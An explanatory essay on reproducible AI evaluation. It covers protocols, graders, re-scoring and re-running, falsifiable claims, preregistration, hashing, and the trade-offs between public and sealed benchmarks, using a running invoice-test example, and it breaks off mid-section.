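# Reproducible Evaluation Protocols for AI Systems and What Small Public Test Sets Can Show

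## What an evaluation protocol is, and what makes its result checkable

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, grades its responses and reports the result, usually as a percentage. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, companies compare them before buying one, and government institutes use them to estimate what a model could do if misused. The evaluation protocol is the full specification of the test: the tasks, the exact version of the system, the software that runs it, the settings, the grading method and the rule for computing the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines the term in much the same way in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

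AI evaluation has no generally established method, according to Paskov, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, who propose a protocol called PREP-Eval. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". So two evaluators can report a score for the same model on the same questions and have followed quite different procedures.

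### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company publishes a test of 200 questions about invoices, and a language model, M, answers 194 of them correctly. Each step in this example has a counterpart in real tests.

Each question is called an item. Item 17, for example, includes the text of an invoice for nine office chairs at 115.00 each, plus 20 per cent tax, with no printed total. The question is "What is the total payable?" and the answer in the key is 1242.00.

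Software called the harness places the item in a prompt, which is the complete text that M receives. The prompt might also include general instructions, one or two worked examples and a request to put the final answer on a line of its own. In other tests the harness also supplies tools, such as a calculator or a web browser.

Along with the prompt, the harness sends sampling settings. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is; at zero, the software takes the most probable token. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to a shortlist of likely tokens, and a third caps the length of the response. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how models handle individual characters, gives a full list of its settings: temperature 0,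 top-p 1.0 (which switches the shortlist off), no penalty for repetition, and a cap of 2,048 tokens, or 8,192 when the model reasons at length before it answers. If the cap cuts M off before it reaches the total, an answer that would have been right is marked wrong.

M then outputs "The total due is 1,242." One attempt at one item is a rollout, and the protocol has to fix how many rollouts M gets. *ReplaySCM* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, does not record this number uniformly. It stores one response for each pair of model and problem, but for some pairs the evaluators called the model again, with the same prompt and settings, until the response met a validity criterion. They did not select responses for correctness, but a reader still cannot tell how often a model would have produced a usable response on its first try, which may be what matters to anyone who wants to build a product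 on the model.

The grader comes last and turns the output into a verdict. It can be a script, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. Inspect's guide to the *Log Viewer* divides a comparison script's work into extracting the answer from the text and then comparing it with the key. Either step can fail. In one of the guide's examples, a script treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. On item 17, that script would mark M wrong for a correct total.

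The scoring rule awards one point per correct item and divides the total by 200, which gives M a score of 97 per cent. With several rollouts per item, the evaluator would also have to choose between scoring the average, the majority answer and the best attempt, which measure different things.

### Three ways to check the 97 per cent

An outsider who doubts M's score can check it in three ways.

Re-scoring means regrading M's frozen outputs (its raw responses, stored unchanged) without running M again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to do this with one command in Inspect. The command applies the original grader or a different one to a stored log and by default keeps the old grades next to the new. If two of M's six failures turn out to be correct totals with an unexpected comma, the count rises to 196. It could also fall if the script had accepted some wrong totals.

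Re-running means producing new outputs from the same version of M, on the same items, under the same protocol. If M gets 188 this time instead of 194, either M varies from run to run or the published protocol omits something that affected the result.

Replication on new items means writing new invoice questions to the same specification and testing M on those. If M got 194 on the old questions and 160 on 200 new ones, the old score depended a good deal on which questions were used.

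| Check | What the outsider needs | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Frozen outputs, the answer key, the grader | Wrong entries in the key, right answers marked wrong (or the reverse), slips in adding up |
| Re-running | Items, prompts, harness, settings, grader, and access to the same version of the system | A lucky run, undisclosed retries, missing settings, altered outputs |
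| Replication on new items | The specification for writing items, people able to write and answer new ones, access to the system | Memorised answers, a prompt tuned to the old items, an unusually easy selection |

The checks do not substitute for one another. A faulty grader makes the same mistakes on every re-run, so two runs that agree on all 200 items are no evidence that the grader is right. If M had memorised the answer key, it would score well on every re-run, and re-scoring its outputs would confirm the result. Only new items would reveal the memorisation. Replication can also mislead, because a different score on new items may only mean that the new items are harder.

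(Researchers do not use these words uniformly. "Reproduction" and "replication" swap meanings between fields, as the newsletter essay *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run* warns, so it is safer to name what stays fixed and what changes.)

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings. If a model does the grading, they should keep its logs too. An Inspect log already holds most of this, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*: the input, output, target and score for each item, together with the model and its generation settings. If someone later corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the earlier value and can record who made the change and why. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning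 tests, goes further and publishes model outputs, costs and individual task scores from its public testing. Its harness for the first two versions of the test is also open source.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for evaluation results, has fields for settings such as temperature because leaderboards frequently leave them out. It also records whether the developer or an independent party ran the test. But the file with individual prompts and outputs is optional, so a record can follow the format without including any outputs for an outsider to re-score.

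### A claim that can fail

Checking a number is of limited use if the claim based on it, such as "M is reliable with invoices", is compatible with any number. If M had answered 150 items correctly, its vendor could still have defended the claim by saying that 75 per cent is reliable for difficult invoices, that customers' invoices are simpler, or that a newer version does better.

A falsifiable claim states in advance which observable result would show it to be false. For M it might read:

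> In a run on 1 November 2026, the snapshot of M dated 1 September 2026 will correctly answer at least 190 of the 200 items in version 1.0 of the invoice test. The run will use version 1.0 of the harness at temperature 0, with one attempt per item, and the released script will grade the answers.

A result of 189 or lower falsifies the claim. The snapshot and the date stop the vendor from pointing to another version of M, and the number of attempts rules out unreported retries. Naming the script prevents anyone from changing the grader after the outputs are collected, and the pass mark defines "reliable". The claim has to be far narrower than the sentence it replaces so that a result can falsify it.

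The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to separate science from pseudo-science. Popper (1963), in *Science as Falsification*, contrasts Einstein's theory of gravitation with astrology and with Freud's and Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and the absence of that displacement in 1919 would have refuted it. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who dies trying to save the child, so neither case could refute it. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it can conflict with some conceivable observation, and that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions. Testability also comes in degrees. A pass mark of 198, for example, exposes the claim about M to more risk than a pass mark of 150.

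Popper adds in a note that the parties must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. The usual way to do this is preregistration, a time-stamped record of the protocol and pass mark. Without it, the vendor can rescue the claim after a score of 185, for instance by calling eight of the failed invoices "ambiguous". Popper called such a rescue a "conventionalist stratagem" and wrote that it is always possible but lowers the scientific status of the theory it saves.

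### Passing a test that M could have failed

A claim can be falsifiable and still pass a test that had little chance of exposing its flaws. The philosopher Deborah Mayo built a theory of evidence around this problem. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she takes the word "severity" from Popper, who in her view never adequately defined it. Her minimum requirement is that agreement with a claim is no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce that agreement. The stronger version is that passing a test counts as evidence to the extent that the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo expresses this as the probability that the test would have found evidence against the claim just if the claim is false.

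Her example of a test without severity is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. The researchers had a model that purportedly predicted which chemotherapy would suit a patient, and they validated it on held-out samples. According to a student who raised the alarm, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The original claim was falsifiable, but the researchers' validation procedure could not have falsified it.

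The invoice test can lose its severity in similar ways. If the company tried thirty prompts on the 200 items and reported the best result, a good score was likely whether or not M handles invoices well. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of items and compute the final score on another. It calls not doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Choosing the pass mark of 190 after seeing the score of 194 would be even worse. Mayo compares this to a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints the bull's-eye around the bullet holes.

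Severity also depends on which error one is worried about. Consider the broader claim that M answers at least 95 per cent of invoice questions of this kind correctly, and assume the 200 items are a random draw from all such questions. If M's true rate were 90 per cent, it would get 190 or more right by luck less than 1 per cent of the time, so the test is severe against that error. If the true rate were 94 per cent, the claim would still be false, but M would pass about a third of the time.

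A test can also be too easy in a way that no pass mark can fix. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) draws on Popper and Mayo to design a test that an algorithm would probably fail if it did not predict what it is supposed to predict. A crude version for invoices would run a script that returns the largest number on the page. If the script also scored 190, the test could not distinguish reading an invoice from spotting a large number.

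### Refutability applied to language models

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026; a revision of *The Refutability Gap*, first posted in December 2025) applies Popper's criterion to the more ambitious claim that language models reason their way to new science. The rival explanation is that they retrieve existing work and present it without attribution. Mossel argues that current reporting leaves no way to decide between the two, for four reasons. Outsiders cannot search the training data, so they cannot establish that a finding is new. Providers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Researchers seldom publish the full transcript, which hides how much of the idea came from the human. Reports also omit failed attempts and any estimate of what the same people would have achieved without the model.

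Mossel's remedy is to disclose four things for any discovery credited to an AI system: the training code (T), the training data in searchable form (D), the model's architecture and weights (A), and the complete log of prompts and responses (P). The log is the easiest to supply. The data matter most, but the major commercial models don't come with them. Mossel names IBM's Granite family as an exception.

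This demand goes beyond Popper's criterion, which requires only that a claim rule something out. "The model did not copy this proof" rules out a near-duplicate of the proof in the training data, but outsiders have no way to look for one. The complaint is therefore serious, but it is better described as one about checkability than about refutability. It also bears more on the origin of a result than on its truth, since a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing where the model got it.

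The full list would be excessive for the invoice test. Anyone can check whether M gets 190 items right without seeing its training code. The training data become relevant once someone claims that M can read invoices, because the data might include these 200. If the data are missing, a partial remedy is to compare a model's performance on older and on newly derived knowledge, as Mossel suggests, which is close to replication on new items.

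### Public, private and bounded test sets

Whether M could have been exposed to the items before the test depends on who has access to them. A public test set is a fixed, finite set of items, with their answers or tests, that anyone can download. A private test set consists of items that the evaluator withholds from developers and the public, permanently or until the test is over.

A test set is bounded when its items form a fixed, finite list. Public and private sets are both usually bounded. A score on a bounded set directly describes performance on its items, so M's 97 per cent on the invoice test describes how M did on those 200 items. NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction affects rankings.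 On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, where the uncertainty is larger.

Going from "194 of these 200" to "good with invoices" is an even bigger step. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that this step is an inference, and that anyone who makes it already assumes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

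People who accept all of this still disagree about what the company should do with its 200 questions. Some think it should publish everything, including M's outputs and the grading script, because otherwise outsiders have to take the 97 per cent on trust. Others think it should keep the items sealed at least until the test is over, because a model already exposed to the questions can score well without the ability they are meant to measure. A third group thinks no fixed test, open or sealed, can support a claim that M is reliable in general, so the company should claim only what M did on these items under these conditions.

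## The case for publishing everything: items, outputs and grading scripts

The idea that evaluators should share their tests goes back to speech recognition. By 1970 US government funding for speech and translation research had largely collapsed, partly because John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, had argued that the field produced impressive demonstrations and little knowledge. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, revived the funding on the condition that every team worked on the same task with the same data and a neutral agency computed the scores. The linguist Mark Liberman describes the arrangement in the lecture *Reproducible Research and the Common Task Method* (2015). The organisers publish a detailed evaluation plan, the scoring software and the training data before anyone competes, so no team can pick a flattering measure afterwards.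 The teams also meet regularly to explain their methods, which helps successful methods spread.

The statistician David Donoho makes a broader version of the argument in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for the combination of shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and open challenges with a common score. Far more people will check a result if it takes one download and one command than if it takes a month of correspondence with the original team, and they can then build on the work. Donoho credits this cycle of checking and building with much of machine learning's rapid progress.

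This history supports a slightly weaker policy than publishing everything. In the common task method, the organisers held back the final test data until the teams had been evaluated, but they also had a referee. A company that writes, runs and grades its own invoice test has no referee, and the files are all an outsider could check.

NIST, which was called the National Bureau of Standards when it refereed Wayne's programme, released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models in January 2026. The draft, AI 800-2, comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and it asked for comments on which are already established and which are only emerging. It expects well-documented reports to help people who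 buy AI systems as well as those who test them. Good documentation doesn't require publication, though, since an evaluator can record everything and show it only to a client.

### One failure refutes, no number of passes proves

The claim "M always returns the correct total" covers every invoice of the relevant kind, including those nobody has written yet. One wrong total shows that the claim is false, but 200 correct totals don't prove it, because M could fail on the 201st invoice. A small public test can therefore refute a universal claim like this, but can give it only weak support.

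The best argument for publishing a small test is that even one failure can refute a claim. Someone with one invoice and a laptop can overturn a large company's claim, provided that other people can check the failure. A bare report that M got an invoice wrong is easy to dismiss, because the answer key may have had an error, the length cap may have cut the response off, or the critic may have used an older version of M. If the item, prompt, settings, raw output and grader are public, anyone can check each of these explanations. If M's output varies from run to run, the failure may not recur, and the stored output is then the main evidence that it happened.

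Vendors seldom say "always", however. A single failure does not refute a claim of "at least 95 per cent". Refuting it requires a sample that represents the customers' invoices and contains more failures than a 95 per cent success rate would plausibly produce. The run itself can prove or refute a claim about the published list alone, such as "at least 190 of these 200 in this run". One verified success proves that a model *can* do a task, but a hundred failures do not prove that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked.

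*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models answer the questions they can answer and admit when they can't. Some of the questions are invented, such as who painted a certain mural in a town that does not exist, and the only correct response to these is "don't know". Mistral-Small-3.2-24B gave that response to 200 of the 213 invented questions. Its other 13 responses refute any claim that it always admits ignorance on questions like these.

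Qwen3-8B gave the correct response to all 213 invented questions, which doesn't prove that it always will. It also declined to answer 312 of the 867 questions that did have answers, so some of its perfect record may come from a general reluctance to answer. A simple classifier that looked only at words and letter sequences ranked invented questions above real ones almost perfectly (0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a model might pick up the same surface cues.

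### A full release, step by step

*Know2Guess* is also a good example of what a full release contains. It has 1,200 questions, of which 960 come from existing public question sets and 240 are invented. Meng and colleagues used 120 of the questions during development to settle the prompts, grading rules and reporting code, and kept the other 1,080 for the test.

Before scoring any test answers, they computed a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the files that could affect the result. These included the questions, the model and prompt configurations, the list of planned experiments, the harness, the grader and the code that aggregates the scores.

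The team then ran nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All nine received the standard prompt, and three also received three alternative prompts, for a total of 18 complete runs and 19,440 stored responses. The team accepted a file of raw responses only if it passed two checks. The hash of the question file used in the run had to match the frozen hash, which rules out a run on edited questions. The response file also had to contain exactly the 1,080 expected question identifiers, which rules out dropping hard questions. When a technical fault affected a partial run, the team discarded the output and restarted from the first question.

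Finally, they graded the same stored responses under two rules. The strict rule requires the answer to be in the format specified in the prompt, while the normalised rule ignores small differences in punctuation and layout. Eight of the nine models got the same score under both, but FLAN-T5-Large rose from 90 correct responses under the strict rule to 139 under the normalised one. Readers who prefer another rule can apply it to the same files.

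| Part of the release | What *Know2Guess* includes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Items and answer key | All 1,200 questions, with sources and grading rules | Look for wrong, ambiguous or duplicate items |
| Prompts | Four templates, word for word | Send a model the same text |
| Model identity and settings | The exact repository version of each model, temperature 0, length caps | Run the same model again |
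| Raw outputs | Every response from the 18 runs | Grade the responses again |
| Grader | Both grading rules as working code | Find right answers that it rejects, or try another rule |
| Analysis | Graded outputs, random seeds, summary files | Recompute the scores and error margins |
| Audits | Checks for duplicates and overlaps, and the word-based classifier | See the weaknesses that the team already knows about |

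### What a hash shows

The team used SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "1242.00" to "1243.00" in the invoice key changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The invoice company could publish the hash of its answer key on Monday and the key itself on Friday, and anyone could confirm that the company had not edited the key in between.

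A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that their content is correct or where an output came from. An answer key full of errors still has a valid hash. A dishonest vendor could type M's answers by hand and hash the result, or run M ten times and hash only the best run.

A hash also doesn't show when it was made. Meng and colleagues report that they hashed their files before scoring, but they describe no timestamp from an outside body, so readers have to trust their account of the order.

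PRML, an open-source tool, is meant to show that an evaluator set the pass mark before running the test. Its developer describes it in a 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. Before a run, the evaluator writes nine fields, including the metric, the pass mark and the dataset, into a small file. The tool hashes the file, and an independent authority timestamps the hash. Anyone can later check whether the file has changed and whether the result met the pass mark. The developer acknowledges that the timestamp shows that "the bar was locked first", but not that the result is correct.

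PRML cannot yet show that an evaluator registered the pass mark before running the test, because it cannot tie the file to evidence from the run itself. The developer calls this the main technical gap. For now, an evaluator could run the test privately, look at the score and then register a pass mark just below it. An evaluator could also register several pass marks and reveal only the convenient one, unless a public registry shows them all.

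Committing to a pass mark by publishing a hash of it can also reveal the mark. If the hashed file contains only a whole number from 0 to 200, an outsider can hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it, then publish the string later with the number.

### Recomputing a result without the model

Stored results are most useful when a model is expensive to run or its provider may withdraw it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations, asked the models to predict the results and computed the correlation between prediction and behaviour. Several were commercial models that outsiders can use only through their providers.

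When a model saw the exact questions and predicted its own behaviour on them, its predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at 0.24. When it predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" instead, those predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28. The first result therefore doesn't show any self-knowledge beyond general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

This conclusion depends on a comparison between two modest numbers, so a sceptical reader will want to check how robust it is. Blandfort and Pawar released their code and measurements, so a reader can regenerate the tables without calling any model, leave out an evaluation, or use a different measure of correlation. Finding a grader's mistakes still requires the raw responses, because these checks start from the measurements.

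The two researchers also limited their freedom to choose a result. They selected prompts and settings on a development set, specified their claims before seeing the final results, and evaluated the frozen test set once. In Mayo's terms, this makes the test more severe.

### Preregistration

Releasing one run in full doesn't reveal the runs that the evaluator left out. If the invoice company published every file from the best of its thirty prompts, an outsider could reproduce the 97 per cent exactly and still be misled.

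The main argument for preregistration in *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell, Paskov, Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) is that commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems well. They can do so without falsifying anything, by reporting only the benchmarks on which a system does well or choosing the most flattering metric. In the documents they publish with new models, large developers say little about why they chose the benchmarks they report or whether they ran others. Drug companies once buried unfavourable trials in a similar way, and most jurisdictions now require them to register their methods and analysis plans before a clinical trial. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

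The protocol has six phases, which *PREP-Eval v1.0* lists with their steps. For the invoice test, they would go roughly as follows:

1. The company states the purpose, for example deciding whether M can process invoices without a human check, and what would count as success.
2. It chooses the method and specifies the analysis, including the score it will compute and how it will treat unreadable answers.
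3. It writes a project plan and submits everything so far to a time-stamped repository. This is the preregistration.
4. It tries the set-up on a few invoices, records any changes, and then collects M's responses to all 200.
5. It carries out the planned analysis and estimates the uncertainty.
6. It draws conclusions and completes the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

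The final report is essential because the protocol allows many changes along the way. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and the fifth phase even lets evaluators adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. Such adjustments are sensible when the data contain something unexpected, but they can also turn a disappointing result into a good one. Preregistration gives readers an earlier version to compare with the final one, although it doesn't prevent evaluators from improving a result this way. Readers should put less weight on any conclusion that depends on a late change.

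### How often evaluators do any of this

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines how evaluators report their results. It combines existing databases, including *Every Eval Ever*, into one collection of 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and roughly 102,000 results. Each benchmark's record has a field for a link to a preregistration, and the field was empty for all 635. The reported share with a link is 0.0 per cent, and a single link would have rounded to 0.2 per cent.

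The figure shows that preregistrations almost never appear in the public record, but evaluators may still write them. The software assembles its records from leaderboards, papers and result files, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. The count could therefore miss an evaluator who registered a plan elsewhere.

PRML's developer found a similar gap in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for testing AI applications. The sandbox asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but the developer's appeal on Manifund reports that a reader can recover the decision rule in only three of the 29 published case studies. The developer has an interest in finding a gap, but has published the count for each document, so others can check it.

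More basic information is missing too. Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5 per cent of these lacked at least one of the few settings needed for a re-run. The temperature was missing from 93.9 per cent and the cap on response length from 95.6 per cent. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators had filled in an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic fields and the developers 0.0 per cent. Again, the software may have missed some of this information in the papers.

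These omissions matter when scores differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than their threshold of five percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the reported scores for GPT-5 range from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. On a general knowledge test, one organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9 per cent and another gave it 61.8. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of quite different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Without the exact version and settings, a reader cannot tell whether the results conflict.

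### The cost of disclosure, and what it cannot buy

Critics of full disclosure object that it does not make a result true. They also object that it takes a lot of work, and it does. Carro and colleagues cite a review of 24 benchmarks in which 17 lacked easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the original results. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists and forms are a heavy burden on evaluators, who have historically not adopted them widely. An assurance firm told PRML's developer that the firm's testing plans already fix the criteria in advance, so an extra layer of proof may add little for its clients.

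Documenting an evaluation is easier during the run than afterwards. A harness such as Inspect logs most of the settings as it runs, while reconstructing them for a test from last year is slow. Checking the results can also be cheap. The nine standard runs in *Know2Guess* took a little over two hours in total on gaming graphics cards (the largest model needed eight). An evaluation in which agents work for hours with paid tools costs far more to repeat, and papers about agents often disclose too little for anyone to try.

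Some material should stay private. Customers' invoices contain personal and commercial information, and a correct answer in a test of weapons knowledge may be dangerous. An evaluator can still publish hashes of such files and let a trusted outsider inspect them, but then everyone else has to trust that outsider.

The other half of the objection is correct. Publishing every file lets other people find the faults in a bad test, but it does not fix them. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high documentation score as evidence of a good evaluation, although the score measures only how much they wrote down.

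*Know2Guess* itself probably contains a faulty question. A sample medical question printed in the paper asks for the exception to "all the following may be seen" in the liver of a chronic alcoholic, but no list follows. As printed, the question has no unique answer, yet the key gives "Chronic hepatitis". Medicine was also the best model's worst subject, with a score of 25 per cent, even counting credit for admitting ignorance on the invented questions. The models may be weak at medicine, many medical questions may have lost their options, or the grader may be too strict about wording. The scores alone cannot show which of these explanations hold, but the questions, responses and grader are public, so anyone can check.

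Publishing everything carries one risk that better software does not reduce. Once the 200 invoices and their answers are online, the company cannot take them back, and the next version of M may be trained on them. Meng and colleagues accept this about their own test. They write that a public benchmark "supports independent reproduction but cannot prove absence from pretraining", and they recommend pairing it with a hidden test that a trusted party refreshes.

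## The case for keeping the test sealed

If the next version of M gets 199 of the 200 published invoices right, outsiders can't easily tell whether it can read invoices in general or has memorized these 200. People who want to keep tests sealed think this doubt is more harmful than losing outside checks.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) defend a demanding version of this view in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning competitions, so they have an interest in recommending competitions as the solution. They also draw on more than a decade of contests in which entrants exploited any flaw that gave them an advantage.

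### When an item counts as leaked

Published tests used to work well. Researchers trained a model from scratch on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part, and thousands of papers reused the same test sets. When other researchers collected new images for ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Sculley and colleagues say they had expected heavy reuse to do more harm.

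They think language models differ in two ways. The training data now covers so much of the web that it is very hard to tell whether it includes a particular item. People also want to know whether a model can solve problems unlike any in its training data, which is a higher standard than doing well on similar problems. Many good test problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Once a model has been exposed to the solution, that problem and its close variants can no longer show whether the model could have found the solution on its own.

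Leakage is any route by which a model gets information it should not have, and contamination is one form of it. In a Kaggle contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgot to reset the timestamps, so competitors could predict the answers from the timestamps alone. The organisers had also computed the artificial signals at a slightly lower numerical precision than the background, which made the signals detectable. In a Kaggle earthquake contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data and included a graph of it.

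Since careful people made these mistakes, Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule of thumb that evaluators should treat an item as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. No published, fixed test can satisfy this rule, so evaluators sometimes have to choose between a result that others can reproduce and one that leakage cannot have inflated. Sculley and colleagues would put protection from leakage, which they call robustness, ahead of reproducibility. They would replace fixed tests with repeatable processes and treat each score as a result from one point in time.

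For the invoice test, the company would keep a fixed procedure instead of a fixed list of invoices. Every quarter it would collect 200 new invoices, run all the models on them at about the same time and then retire the set. Readers could compare the models within a quarter, but they could not read much into a rise from 97 to 98 per cent between quarters, because the later invoices may have been easier.

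The rule is a precaution and doesn't show that providers train on the prompts they receive. Taken literally, it allows only one run of a sealed test on a commercial model, because the harness has to send every item to the provider's servers. Many keepers of private tests instead rely on providers' promises not to store prompts. Sculley and colleagues point out that these promises depend on the provider's future policies and the care of everyone who handles the data. Developers have a similar worry about giving their models to evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the combined problem "mutual privacy". Whether private tests stay useful for longer is a separate, empirical question.

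### How sealed tests work, and who has to be trusted

The simplest design is the split leaderboard. Kaggle divides the test data in two, and during the contest entrants can see their scores on the first part and use them to improve. The final ranking uses the second part, on which entrants have had no feedback, so an entrant who tuned a model to quirks of the first part will probably drop. Outsiders have to trust the host to divide the data fairly and to keep the second part secret from every entrant. The host can partly enforce that secrecy by running the submitted models on its own machines, without network access.

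Some evaluators publish part of a test and keep the rest private. FACTS Grounding, for example, releases half of its items so that evaluators can compare a model's scores on the public and private halves. A much higher score on the public half suggests that the model was trained on it.

In a few competitions, nobody has to guard the answers because they don't exist yet. In CAFA 5, a biology contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that laboratories had not yet worked out, and the organisers graded the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems that programmers reported in the meantime. The invoice company could do the same by freezing M in September and testing it on invoices that suppliers issue in October. This is probably the most convincing sealed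 design, since test items can't leak before they exist. It works only for subjects that keep producing new items, and someone still has to collect and grade them honestly.

NIST started its own sealed programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. A data provider gives NIST a task and an original dataset that others cannot access. A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs it on the data in a closed environment. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its data, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others. NIST (2026) plans to publish the dataset's name, the task, the metric, and each model's score with its uncertainty, but its list does not include the test items or the models' outputs.

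Outsiders therefore have to trust NIST to store the data securely and grade correctly, and the data providers to label their data correctly. NIST does not sell models, which makes it easier to trust than most companies. But participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can stay away. The programme also has a very short record. It began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and video events, and results from a single model. The FAQ for NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

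In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an occasional exam modelled on the science olympiads for school pupils. The organisers would publish the rules in advance, including the response format, time limits and scoring approach. They would collect tasks through an open call, seal the ones they choose and publish a hash of the encrypted archive. Entrants would commit to a fixed version of their model before the organisers reveal any task, and the organisers would run every entry through the same harness. Two to four weeks after the results, they would release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness. Even the kinds of task would stay secret until the exam, so M's developer would not know whether to expect invoices.

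Freezing the entries is meant to stop developers from using the exam to choose among variants of a model, which they could do even if the questions were sealed. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers from anonymous models, providers tested up to 27 private variants of a model before making one public. An Olympiad entrant could still compare 27 variants in-house, but not on the exam.

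An Olympiad would depend heavily on its organisers. Cruz and Aji would split the work between separate groups for rules, tasks, running the models and reporting, so that no group controls the whole process. They would also bar task authors from entering models in the same round, unless strict rules kept those authors away from the sealed tasks. Nobody has tested the proposal. The pilot they describe has only five to ten tasks, each with 100 to 500 items, and they concede that a ranking based on so few tasks may reflect which abilities the committee happened to pick.

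A design called hashmarks keeps the questions public and hides only the answers. It is meant for subjects such as biological weapons, where the answer key would be dangerous. Experts write questions with short, unambiguous answers and hash the answers. An auditor then sends each expert the other experts' questions and keeps only those on which enough experts arrive at the same hash. This lets the auditor confirm that the experts agree without reading any answers. A developer runs its model on the published questions, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

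An answer has to match the key exactly. "1,242" and "1242.00" have different hashes, so a correct total in the wrong format would count as a failure, and nobody could spot the error by looking at the key. As with a hashed pass mark, outsiders can also recover an answer by trying every possibility. To slow them down, the design uses a hash function that takes about a minute per guess, and it mixes the question into each hash so that work on one question doesn't help with the next. If the answer is an amount below 10,000.00, there are about a million possibilities. One processor core would need almost two years to try them all, but a thousand cores would need about 17 hours. A language model could speed up the search by suggesting the most likely answers first.

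Hashmarks also do little to stop contamination by people who know the subject, who can answer the public questions themselves and train a model on their answers. Because developers run the test on their own models, outsiders have to trust the reported result, and a developer who wants a model to look harmless can report a low score.

### Which parts to hide

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, classify tests by how public their content is and how public their design is. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching responses to the key and the way of combining the results. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, has public content and a public design. The SEAL leaderboards run by the data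 company Scale AI have private content and a design that is only partly public.

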